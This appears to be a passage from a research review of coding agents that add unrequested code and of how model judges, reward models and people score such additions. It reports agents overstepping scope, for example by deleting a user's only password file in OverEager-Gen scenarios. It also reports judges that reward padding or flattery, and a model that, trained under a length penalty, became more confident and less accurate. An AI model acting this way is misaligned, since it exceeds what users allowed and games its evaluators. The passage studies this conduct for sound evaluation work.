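Users may also want code that is unneeded by every one of these checks, such as a clearer error message that no test covers and no developer thought to write. Hu left human labelling to future work, though the researchers have prepared 80 code units for people to mark as required, over-editing or unsure. Two model judges agreed on 72 of them. Human labels would only show whether people think a unit is required, and someone could call a unit over-editing but still choose the patch that contains it.

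### Removing the unneeded code

A developer with a new request has no benchmark tests to prune against, so Hu tried ways of cleaning up patches without them. One was to show a model its own patch and ask it to justify or drop each change. This removed only 35.5% of the unneeded code, but 65.7% of the code units it dropped were unneeded, and 98.2% of the patches still passed.

The other way was to remove a unit whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but only 46.3% of the removed units were unneeded, because neither set of tests covered everything the fix had to do. Of the 2,495 patches pruned this way, 89.1% still resolved the task.

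That 89% overstates how reliable the pruning is, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one code unit. The procedure never removes a patch's last code unit, so it could not change the code in those patches. The roughly 270 failures must have come from the other 1,027, a failure rate of just over a quarter.

Experimenters working with benchmark tasks can do much better because they have both the benchmark's tests and the developer's patch. After the researchers removed every code unit that their stronger check had marked unneeded, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed that check, although many of these had nothing to remove.

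### Turning pruned patches into matched pairs

A preference experiment could use an original patch and its pruned copy as a matched pair. This is an inference from the pruning results; Hu did not collect preferences.

The experimenter would pick a patch with a unit from the second row of the table, remove only that unit, and rerun the tests and scripts. Both versions then contain the same fix, but the original has one addition. A person should compare the removed unit with the request, because the developer's fix is only one reading of the request. The pair would still need a filler control, since the original is longer.

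The main advantage of using real patches is that an agent, not the experimenter, chose the addition. A random sample of units from real patches would reflect what agents add in practice, at least where the addition can be separated from the fix.

After the unneeded code is removed, the patch's tests and the agent's closing summary may still refer to it. In patches with both added tests and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test units referred to names that appear only in the unneeded code. Those tests would fail in the pruned version, so the experimenter has to remove them from both versions. Any mention of the unneeded code in the summary also has to be removed from both, unless the experiment is testing disclosure.

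A second set of pairs could use the 408 units with no detected effect, which Hu describes as guards that do nothing and duplicate checks. If evaluators like additions for what they do, they should choose the original patch more often when its extra unit changes behaviour than when it does not. If the two preference rates are about the same, evaluators may be rewarding the appearance of thoroughness. These units would not work as filler, though, because they look like error handling.

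### How tasks and prompts affect what agents add

The choice of benchmark affects whether an agent seems to add too much. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared agents' patches with reference solutions on five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches were larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, although both test feature implementation. FeatBench gives the agent no implementation hints, while most FeatureBench tasks leave the outlines of the missing functions in place.

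Building tasks with a known minimal answer is one way to avoid relying on a reference solution. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took correct solutions to 400 programming problems and broke each in a controlled way, so the smallest repair was known. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 rewrote more than they had to. Telling the models to preserve the original code reduced the average excess edit distance, which measures how far a repair goes beyond the minimal one, from 0.195 to 0.131. It also raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 2.3 percentage points. The programming problems were small, however, and Hu cites work on whole repositories in which asking for minimal patches barely helped.

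In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FixedBench by applying the correct fix to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks before the agent started. The agent still received the bug report, but the right response was to leave the code alone. Agents were not penalized for changing tests, comments or documentation. Five recent models made unneeded code changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

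The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The table gives the share of tasks in which two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

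Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs under the last two instructions. Telling it that making no change was acceptable was mostly enough. But the same instruction led to more errors when Gloaguen and colleagues applied an incorrect fix instead of the correct one. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 81.3% of cases, up from 70.7% with the bug report only, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 93.6%, up from 77.3%.

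FixedBench tasks would suit a preference experiment in one respect, because the requested fix is already in the code and doesn't have to be separated from the additions. In 87.1% of the Sonnet runs that ended in unneeded edits, the agent had fixed a problem similar to the reported one, which some users might well want. However, evaluators would be comparing a patch with no patch, and many would assume that the agent without a patch had failed. Both versions therefore need a message explaining that the reported bug is already fixed.

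Prompts can also state what an agent may touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the OverEager-Gen benchmark. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains junk and an old file with the only copy of the production passwords. Deleting the password file counts as overstepping. The benchmark measures actions outside the permitted scope rather than extra code.

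For 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts that were identical except that one included a block stating what the user had consented to. All the runs used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Removing the block raised the share of scenarios in which the model GLM-4.6 overstepped from zero to 17.1%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 3.9% to 15.8%. But these scenarios were hand-picked. In a larger set of 500 that also varied the style of the prompt, the files and the possible traps, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

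Pruning a single patch is a safer way to create a matched pair than running an agent twice, once with "change nothing else" in the prompt, because the two runs could easily produce different fixes. Evaluators should see both versions with the same request, worded as an ordinary user would word it. If the request forbids extra changes, an evaluator who chooses the minimal version may just be enforcing that instruction.

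In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask coding agents to refactor small, already clean Java programs up to ten times in a row, without saying what to improve. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, although most of the measured improvement in quality came in the first turn. The researchers did not check whether the code still worked afterwards. These edits may have been wasteful, but it's hard to call them unrequested when the user asked for more refactoring every time, so a preference experiment needs requests that an agent can finish.

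## Model judges scoring code with added functions, logging and error handling

In two published experiments, researchers made matched pairs by adding extra code to existing programs or patches, rather than by pruning it, and compared a model judge's assessments before and after. The code that does the requested work stayed the same each time, which is rare in preference data, but neither experiment collected human judgments.

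### Functions that are never called

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* used programs submitted to beginners' contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site. It covered 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem. The researchers added one function to the top of every program, taken from a correct solution to a different contest problem. Nothing calls this function, so it never runs. In one example, a program about greatest common divisors gains a function that adds two numbers and prints them.

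Six model judges read each problem and program, reasoned step by step, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt asked only whether the code does the task, so a function that never runs should not have affected the answer. The language columns in the table show the percentage-point change in the share of correct programs each judge accepted. The last column shows the change for incorrect programs, averaged over the five languages.

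| Judge | C++ | Python | Java | JavaScript | Go | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.0 | −7.0 | −5.0 | −2.9 | −3.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.8 | −8.4 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +3.3 | +1.9 | +2.8 | +4.7 | +5.3 | +2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.3 | −3.5 | +3.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.4 | −4.6 | −4.5 | +2.8 | −3.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.3 | −6.1 | 0.0 | −2.9 | +1.3 | +3.1 |

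In Python, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 84.7% to 77.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's share rose from 79.7% to 81.6%. Gemini's change is only about four programs out of 200, which could easily be chance. But Gemini accepted more correct programs in every language, and GPT-4o accepted fewer in every language. In total, out of 1,000 correct programs, Gemini accepted about 36 more and GPT-4o about 43 fewer.

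On average, adding the extra function made Gemini more lenient with both correct and incorrect programs, and made GPT-4o a little stricter with both. The two Llama models accepted fewer correct programs and more incorrect ones. The function may have made the programs harder for them to assess, so their results don't necessarily show a preference for or against it.

The result was most consistent in Python, where five of the six judges accepted fewer correct programs. The Python programs were short, so the extra function lengthened them by about 64% on average, compared with roughly 20% in the other languages. The function may have stood out more, or looked more like a part of the solution that the programmer had forgotten to use.

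### Extra length or extra content

The researchers then gave Gemini Python programs with up to eight unused functions. With eight, the correct programs were about six times their original length, and Gemini accepted 89.3% of them. It also accepted 53.4% of the incorrect programs, up from 36.5%. The odds of acceptance roughly doubled for both groups, so Gemini became more lenient overall.

The paper acknowledges that this result could be due to length alone, similar to the length bias in judges of prose. The experiment had no filler control, but another experiment in the paper can serve as a rough one. The researchers replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, which makes a program longer without adding any functions. Averaged over the five languages, this raised Gemini's acceptance of correct programs by 3.8 points, about the same as the 3.6 points for an unused function. Useless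 length therefore seems enough to explain Gemini's leniency.

For GPT-4o, however, renaming the variables hardly changed the acceptance of correct programs (−0.3 points on average), while adding the unused function lowered it by 4.3 points. This suggests that the function itself caused the drop. The comparison is rough, because random names also make code harder to read and may add less length than a function.

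Having Gemini write test cases before judging did not remove the effect. When Python programs contained an unused function, it still accepted 4.0 percentage points more of the correct ones and about 5 points more of the incorrect ones.

All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025. The March 2026 version of *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* adds two even older CodeLlama models as judges. As of December 2026, there is no known replication on current models. The added solution to an unrelated problem is also odd, since few coding agents would paste one in. Logging and error handling are closer to what agents add.

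### Logging and error handling in failed patches

*The effort halo* (Faros AI, 2026) audits the model judge that Faros uses to compare coding models. Faros sells this kind of evaluation to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its judge is hard to fool, but the audit reports a bias in that judge.

The judge scores a patch from 0 to 1 against a rubric written for the task, without running the code. Some models' patches scored suspiciously well despite failing the benchmark's tests. Among patches that passed no tests at all, the highest average for any model was 0.86, and that model had solved only 16% of the tasks. Faros calls this excess credit the "effort halo" because the judge seemed to reward failed code that looked like a thorough engineer's work.

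Models that the judge overrated tended to write more logging (a correlation of +0.71), more error handling (+0.54) and more comments (+0.50). These additions seemed a likely cause of the overrating, but the correlations alone don't show that the judge prefers them.

The researchers had a frontier model add about nine lines of logging, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches. They used an automated check to confirm that the faulty logic stayed the same. The average score fell by 0.05. Scores barely changed when the researchers rescored unchanged patches, so the fall was not just variation between runs. Scores fell by 0.07 in TypeScript and JavaScript, and by 0.03 in Go. Larger additions lowered scores more.

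The correlations and the experiment can both be correct, because a model that writes more logging also differs from other models in how it organises code, which abstractions it picks, and how close its failed patches come to working. If the correlations come from the seven models in the audit's main comparison, one at least as strong as +0.71 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Logging appeared in only about 3% of the real failed patches and error handling in about 10%, too few to explain a bias across nearly all of them.

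Faros concludes that the judge responds to the overall structure of the code, but it reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. Its best evidence is that patches from the same base model scored very differently depending on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Failed patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 under one harness and 0.47 under another. Faros assumes that using the same model holds capability constant, but a better harness can also bring a failed patch closer to working.

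The audit tested comments separately too:

- Adding neutral comments, or comments that repeated the task's wording, changed the score by −0.009.
- Adding comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003.
- Removing the model's original comments changed it by −0.006.

None of these differs reliably from zero. Comments that add nothing are one of the fillers suggested earlier for the page-number experiment, so this result makes it less likely that the judge was only penalising length. But the comments may have added fewer lines than the logging and wrappers, so the comparison is rough.

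*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a catalogue of evaluation failures, reports that judges systematically give too much credit for descriptive comments, clean structure and idiomatic names. The Faros experiments suggest that judges may score commented code highly because of other features of that code, not the comments themselves.

The Faros result may not apply to unrequested additions in general, because the audit used only broken patches, and the additions made them bigger without fixing them. A judge might treat nine lines of logging as a distraction in a patch that misses the problem but as a reasonable precaution in one that solves it. Error-handling wrappers can also change what a program does when something goes wrong, for example by hiding the error, so part of the penalty may have been deserved.

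The penalty is also small. Faros treats two models as tied if their average scores differ by less than about 0.07. A model that added this much logging and error handling to every Python patch would lose 0.05, too little on its own to rank it below an otherwise equal model.

### How a rubric takes points away for additions

The largest falls were on rubric items about whether the patch stayed within its intended scope. Rubrics of this kind almost guarantee that result. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), also from Faros, explains how they work. An agent reads the request and the existing code, then lists what a correct patch must do and weights each item 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). A judge then sees the request, the patch and the items, but not the weights, and marks each item as satisfied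 or not.

**score = total weight of the satisfied items ÷ total weight of all the items**

Here is a made-up rubric for the page-number request:

| Item | Weight | Minimal version | Feature version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 shows the first 20 records | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The link to the last page works | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Pages still hold 20 records by default | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The old test expects the new numbering | 1 | Yes | Yes |
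| The patch makes no unrelated changes | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.9** |

The agent writes the rubric before it sees any patches, so no item gives credit for a page-size option. The option could raise the score only indirectly, by making the judge more likely to tick the other items.

The filler version with redundant comments might keep full marks, because comments on the fix don't count as unrelated changes. The rubric would then rank padding above a useful option. A different rubric could reverse the result by including an item such as "handles invalid page numbers", which would give a patch points for adding error handling.

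Gerek and colleagues adapted their method from Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), who heavily emphasized scope in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. Their instructions call for 4 to 8 items on whether the edits are minimal and local, and 3 to 6 on what they call integrity, which includes avoiding broad refactors and mass renames. These two groups make up about half of the rubric, although some integrity items cover other problems, such as weakened tests.

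In the study, patches that passed the benchmark's tests got nearly full marks for meeting the specification but still lost points for excessive edits. Some of these penalties were probably fair, but the developers' own patches also tended to lose points on the rubric items about minimal edits, because these could be stricter than the developers were about where and how much to change.

Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at 100 tasks to see why some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They had GPT-5 classify the rubric items that these patches failed. It classed 54% as useful, such as items that identified a missed root cause, and 46% as low-value, such as items that required one particular fix. A patch may therefore lose a point for scope only because it differs from the solution the rubric's writer had in mind.

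Gerek and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the agent to write only items that any correct solution could satisfy. Even so, patches that passed the tests scored higher if they resembled the developer's solution, and the gap was widest on the items about which files and functions to change. Scope penalties are therefore hard to interpret, because a judge that seems to penalize additions may instead be rewarding similarity to an expected answer, which is usually small.

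### A judge that preferred minimal patches to working ones

Avraham's *All that glitters*, a post for the AI company AI21 Labs, describes a judge that assessed solutions to SWE-bench tasks in Maestro, the company's system for tuning AI agents. According to Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses company blog posts, the judge strongly preferred solutions that looked like the benchmark's reference answers, choosing minimal, clean and focused patches over less polished ones that worked.

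The researchers first suspected that the judge had seen the reference answers during training. They repeated the test on a newer dataset without that contamination, and the preference remained. They then gave the judge more detailed instructions that put correctness and completeness ahead of minimality and style, and this largely solved the problem.

Plushcap's summary gives no preference rates, so the size of the bias is unclear. The patches differed in correctness and polish as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of additions. A judge that picks a neat but broken patch over a messy working one may be responding to the neatness. The effect of the new instructions is more informative, because it suggests that the preference was partly a default when the judge wasn't told what mattered most.

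### Attention to scope or general strictness

A judge that marks code down for an addition may be penalizing the extra scope, or it may find fault with almost any code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often judges reject correct code without additions. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement, without letting them run tests.

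The models rejected a lot of correct code. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the share they wrongly rejected was between 34.7% and 74.7% when the prompt asked only for a yes or no. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well mostly made this worse:

| Judge | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% |
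| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 88.2% |

Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a short problem description can have more than one reasonable reading. But the reasons the models gave were often poor. In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed an error in the logic, usually without an example to prove it. In another 14.1%, they relied on a requirement they had invented. Complaints about style were rare. Only the study's catch-all category could cover code that does more than the requirement asked.

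A fixed level of strictness can't explain a difference in results within a matched pair, since it affects both versions equally. But added code gives a strict judge more to find fault with. GPT-4o might have rejected programs with an unused function because it judged the function unnecessary, or because it reported an error that wasn't there. The researchers could check this by counting how often the judge's explanations mention the function, and whether they describe it as unnecessary or incorrect.

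Attention to scope explains the Faros judge's scores better than general strictness does. A judge that was merely strict would probably have given lower scores across the whole rubric, but scores fell most on the scope items. Since those items instructed the judge to assess scope, the result doesn't show that it would consider scope without being asked.

Strictness could also make a judge prefer additions. Suppose a judge requires a function to handle negative page numbers, which the user never mentioned. It will reject the minimal version for lacking this check and accept a version that includes it. A strict judge can therefore penalise an unused function but reward unrequested error handling.

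Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running the judge's proposed fix. If the original code passed the tests and the "fix" either behaved identically or broke something, they overturned the rejection. This lowered the false rejection rate on MBPP from 69.0% to 28.9%, averaged over the five models. In a preference experiment, a simpler precaution is to tell the judge that both versions pass the same tests. The judge then has less reason to look for errors and can focus on whether it prefers the version with the addition.

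### Why the judging format matters

The unused-function experiment collected correctness verdicts, and the Faros audit collected rubric scores. Asking the same judge to choose between versions with and without the same addition might produce yet another result.

**A correctness verdict** changes only if the addition affects the judge's assessment of whether the code works. A judge that is confident the page-number fix works will accept both the minimal and the feature version, even if it strongly prefers one. An unchanged verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge has no preference. A changed verdict may mean that the judge misunderstood the code rather than expressed a preference. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of model judges on coding tasks, separates judging whether code works from judging its quality, such as readability and style. Most additions that leave the requested behaviour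 intact are a matter of quality, so a correctness verdict is a poor measure of the judge's preference for them.

A rubric score can reflect a mild dislike of unrelated changes only if the rubric has an item about them. Even a small deduction can have a large effect when developers use the scores to pick a winner. Raghavendra and colleagues used theirs to pick the best of 16 candidate patches. With the made-up rubric for the page-number request, the minimal version scores 1.0 and the feature version 0.9. Always picking the higher score would turn that 0.1 deduction into a preference rate of 0% for the feature version. If the rubric had no item about unrelated changes, the two would tie.

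A pairwise choice draws attention to whatever differs, so the judge mostly decides whether to favor the version with a page-size option. If the judge can't call a tie, even a slight preference can settle the choice. Scoring the versions separately avoids position bias, but Gerek and colleagues note that judges that score code this way, without running it, often give both candidates the same score.

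Zhao and colleagues found that describing one candidate as a refined version caused large shifts in judges' choices in pairwise comparisons. A closing summary that calls the page-size option an improvement might also shift their choices.

An experimenter could measure the effect of the judging format by giving the same judge the minimal, feature, filler and polished versions in all three formats. If the feature version wins most pairwise choices but loses points on the rubric, the judge may favour the added feature even though it can identify it as unrequested.

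Some benchmarks now assess correctness and scope separately. In Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, tests check whether a patch behaves correctly, and a "taste judge" scores qualities such as minimality. The judge can then deduct points for an unrequested feature without also having to decide whether the patch works.

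## Padded and reformatted answers judged by people and by models

Unlike the researchers who added functions or logging to code, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had people, reward models and model judges all choose between the same matched pairs. The pairs are chat answers that differ in style, not scope. But unrequested additions usually make an output longer and often add formatting, and this study shows how large a preference length and formatting can produce by themselves.

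### Rewriting each answer twice

The researchers varied five features: length, list structure, technical jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user or praising the question) and vagueness (touching on many points without explaining any). For length, structure and jargon, they used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. For flattery, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion the answer could agree with, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language technology.

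GPT-4o wrote all the answers. To make a pair that differs in length, it took three steps:

1. It answered the question.
2. It rewrote that answer to be longer, with an instruction to change nothing else. This became the longer version.
3. It rewrote the longer version to be shorter, with the same instruction. This became the shorter version.

Evaluators saw only rewrites, not the original answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method after finding that a model asked to change one feature of a text changes others too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Comparing a longer rewrite with the original would therefore measure the effect of fixing typos as well as length. If both versions are rewrites, both have corrected typos, so they no longer differ in that respect.

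Reber and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average under two conditions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model must fix typos as often when it shortens an answer as when it lengthens one. Second, the changes must affect the score independently of the feature under study, so a typo must lower a long answer's score as much as a short one's.

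### Skew and miscalibration

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the researchers recruited 300 paid raters per feature through Prolific, an online platform. These raters each judged at most three pairs, could call a tie, and had to explain each choice. Judging vagueness required expertise, so three study authors rated those pairs. They considered a preference for vague answers a clear flaw, so their judgments are weaker evidence of what other people like.

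The study has two measures:

**skew = pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature ÷ all pairs**

**miscalibration rate = pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority ÷ all pairs**

Skew is a preference rate for a style feature. Here is a made-up example with five pairs that differ in length:

| Pair | Human majority prefers | Model prefers | Disagreement |
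|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer | Shorter | Yes |
| 2 | Longer | Longer | No |
| 3 | Shorter | Longer | Yes |
| 4 | Shorter | Longer | Yes |
| 5 | Shorter | Shorter | No |

The model's skew is 60% and people's is 40%, a gap of only 20 percentage points. But their choices differ on three of the five pairs, so the miscalibration rate is 60%. Even if the skews were equal, the model and the people might choose the longer version in different pairs.

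### What people and models chose

The table shows how often people and four reward models preferred the version with more of each feature, along with the reward models' miscalibration rates. The upper limit for length follows from the average rate of 39.4% across the five features.

| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
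| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | At most about 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Lower than people's | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | Well below the models' | About 61% | Over 50% |

People and reward models both preferred lists, mostly in the same pairs. People usually chose the shorter answer, while reward models usually chose the longer one. Reward models chose the plainer version over the one with jargon slightly more than half the time, and people did so much more often. At those rates, reward models and people would have disagreed on about 49% of the jargon pairs if their choices had been unrelated, and the actual disagreement rate was no lower.

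Three model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

People preferred the shorter versions, but the strength of that preference is also less certain than the table suggests. Eleven of the 100 length pairs ended in a tie or a three-way split, and the 33.7% preference for longer versions matches 30 of the remaining 89. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 44%, which is below 50% but wide. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs, compared with 40 of 95 for list structure.

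Taking a majority vote also exaggerates a mild preference. If each of three raters had a 39% chance of choosing the longer answer, the majority would choose it in about 34% of pairs. Some of the models' miscalibration must come from noise in the human votes, because three different raters would sometimes have reached a different majority.

### How well the rewrites isolated each feature

In the study's example of list structure, one sentence names three benefits of exercise, and the rewritten version puts numbers in front of nearly the same three.

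The example for length is much less well controlled. It expands a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise to 41 words, partly by adding that jogging and cycling are suitable, that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, and that exercise lowers cortisol. It also changes "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification". Raters who rejected the longer version may have disliked the stiff wording, and models that chose it may have favored the extra facts.

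Rewriting twice can't remove this problem, because lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. This breaks one of the two conditions for errors to cancel, which is that the unintended change must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other pairs may have been better than this example, but the prompt asked for a longer answer without specifying repetition or filler.

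The prompts for the other features raise doubts too:

- **List structure.** The printed prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery and never mentions lists. This is probably a copying error in the paper, but if the researchers really used that prompt, some of the supposedly unstructured answers may have kept their lists.
- **Jargon and flattery.** The rewriting prompts did not tell GPT-4o to leave everything else alone, so these pairs may also differ in length or detail.
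- **Vagueness.** This is the only feature whose prompts asked for two versions of roughly equal length. But the vague version covers more topics in less depth, so the content differs by design.

### Effects that a study of additions must rule out

The 89.5% preference for lists is 2.14 on the logit scale of the page-number regression, about five times the value for a 60% preference. If an assistant lists its added features in bullets and the minimal version has a plain sentence, the bullets could easily affect the preference more than the features do. Both versions therefore need the same formatting, including in the closing message.

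Length could also make people and models appear to disagree. Suppose the content of an added paragraph doesn't affect either group's choices, but its length affects them as it did in this study. People would choose the version with the paragraph about 34% of the time, and reward models about 60% of the time. An experimenter might conclude that models prefer unrequested additions and people don't, when the groups differ only in their response to length. So both groups need to judge the filler control, and the regression needs a separate length coefficient for each.

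But an experimenter can't subtract these numbers from a result about code, because padding repeats what an answer already said, while a page-size option adds a new function that someone has to maintain.

The results probably apply best to unrequested explanation, especially if the longer answers often added related facts, as in the exercise example. People's 33.7% preference rate is weak evidence that they dislike such explanations, because they may have been reacting to the wording. The vague answers resemble outputs with a broader scope in that the prompt asked for "a wider range of related aspects". But they gave up detail to cover those aspects, whereas output B in the page-number example contains the whole requested fix as well as the additions.

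### The length gap in arena votes

Data from real arena votes point in the opposite direction on length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six model judges with human votes on 5,000 single-turn Chatbot Arena questions. They also used human ratings of 2,780 responses from BigGen Bench, which scores answers against detailed rubrics. Their statistical model assumes that a judge's underlying score depends on the human score and on other features of the answer:

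**judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature**

Each feature has its own γ. If γ is zero, the judge and people favour the feature equally. A positive γ means the judge favours it more than people do, and a negative γ means the reverse.

| Feature and dataset | γ for GPT-4.1 | Range across six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length, Chatbot Arena | −0.54 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Length, BigGen Bench | −0.39 | −0.83 to −0.39 |
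| Bold text, Chatbot Arena | +0.25 | +0.25 to +0.77 |

Every AI judge favoured longer answers less than people did, and in the arena data every AI judge favoured bold text more. If one of two arena answers becomes longer by one standard deviation but people value it the same as before, the odds that GPT-4.1 chooses it are multiplied by 0.58. For GPT-4.1 nano, which has the largest length coefficient, they are multiplied by 0.13. However, nano's coefficients for bold text and creativity are also about three to four times GPT-4.1's, so it may give more extreme verdicts about everything.

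A judge with a negative γ could still prefer long answers, only less strongly than people do. Even so, the negative sign conflicts with *PRIMEAPE*, where model judges chose the longer response slightly more often than humans did, and with the reward models' choices in the rewriting experiment.

People may like length when it adds useful content and dislike it when it doesn't, while models may be worse at telling the difference. That would fit both the arena votes and the rewriting experiment. Longer arena answers often contain more information, and the voters asked the questions themselves, so they may value completeness. Bharadwaj and colleagues took their length questions from the same site, but had a model stretch the answers. However, the two studies also used different people, models and statistical methods. To test this explanation, an experimenter could show the same evaluators both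 padded answers and answers that are longer because they say more.

Maia Polo and colleagues did not alter the answers, so their coefficients describe associations rather than causal effects. When they analysed technical questions separately, they found no significant differences between people and AI judges, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect. The same length gap may therefore not apply to code.

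### Why correcting for length can move the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried training their reward models not to reward padding. For length, they had GPT-4o lengthen the losing answers in existing preference data, then trained the models to keep ranking those answers below the winners. The models' skew towards longer answers fell from 60.1% to about 45%, closer to people's 33.7%.

But the models' miscalibration rate fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. The models learned to choose the shorter answer more often, but did not clearly get better at recognising when people would choose it. The same treatment for lists, on which models and people already agreed, raised miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3%, although this change could also be due to chance.

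*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named for a problem that can arise when developers remove one bias from a reward model and then use it to train another model. If the second model can no longer raise its score by writing more, it may exploit some other feature that the reward model scores highly.

To demonstrate it, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, with a penalty on length:

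**adjusted reward = original reward − λ × number of tokens ÷ 100**

A larger λ increases the penalty for each token. The researchers ran the training four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
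| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound sure.

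The rise in confidence is small, and the experiment doesn't show that it caused the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in some other way. The result also comes from one small model and one reward model. Still, a developer who checked only answer length would have thought the correction worked.

Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 model responses to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty might therefore also encourage flattery, though flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

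The researchers also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all the answers in one test set, the correction cut the average correlation between length and reward, ignoring its sign, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them length and reward were more strongly correlated than before the correction.

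This matters for experiments on additions because each matched pair contains two answers to the same request. A corrected reward model's scores could be uncorrelated with length across a whole dataset but still be lower for the longer answer in almost every pair. The filler control would reveal this penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers cannot always tell from any score computed on a fixed set of test answers whether a correction removed a bias, moved it or went too far. Their proof describes four cases with identical test results but different outcomes after training, depending on the starting model. Developers can distinguish these outcomes by training with and without the correction, then comparing the quality and several features of the resulting answers. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to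 establish that its correction had succeeded.

Small biases in the training data are also hard to rule out. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting preferences, reports that a reward model can develop a significant formatting bias when less than 1% of its training data is biased.

A length penalty could easily make coding agents cut the wrong things. An agent might keep the page-size option but write it in denser code, and save lines by dropping a test that the project requires. Its patches would be shorter but no closer to what the user asked for. A developer who wants fewer unrequested additions should therefore count them directly, before and after adding the penalty, and check that the agent still does the work the request implies.

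## Developers choosing between two AI code edits

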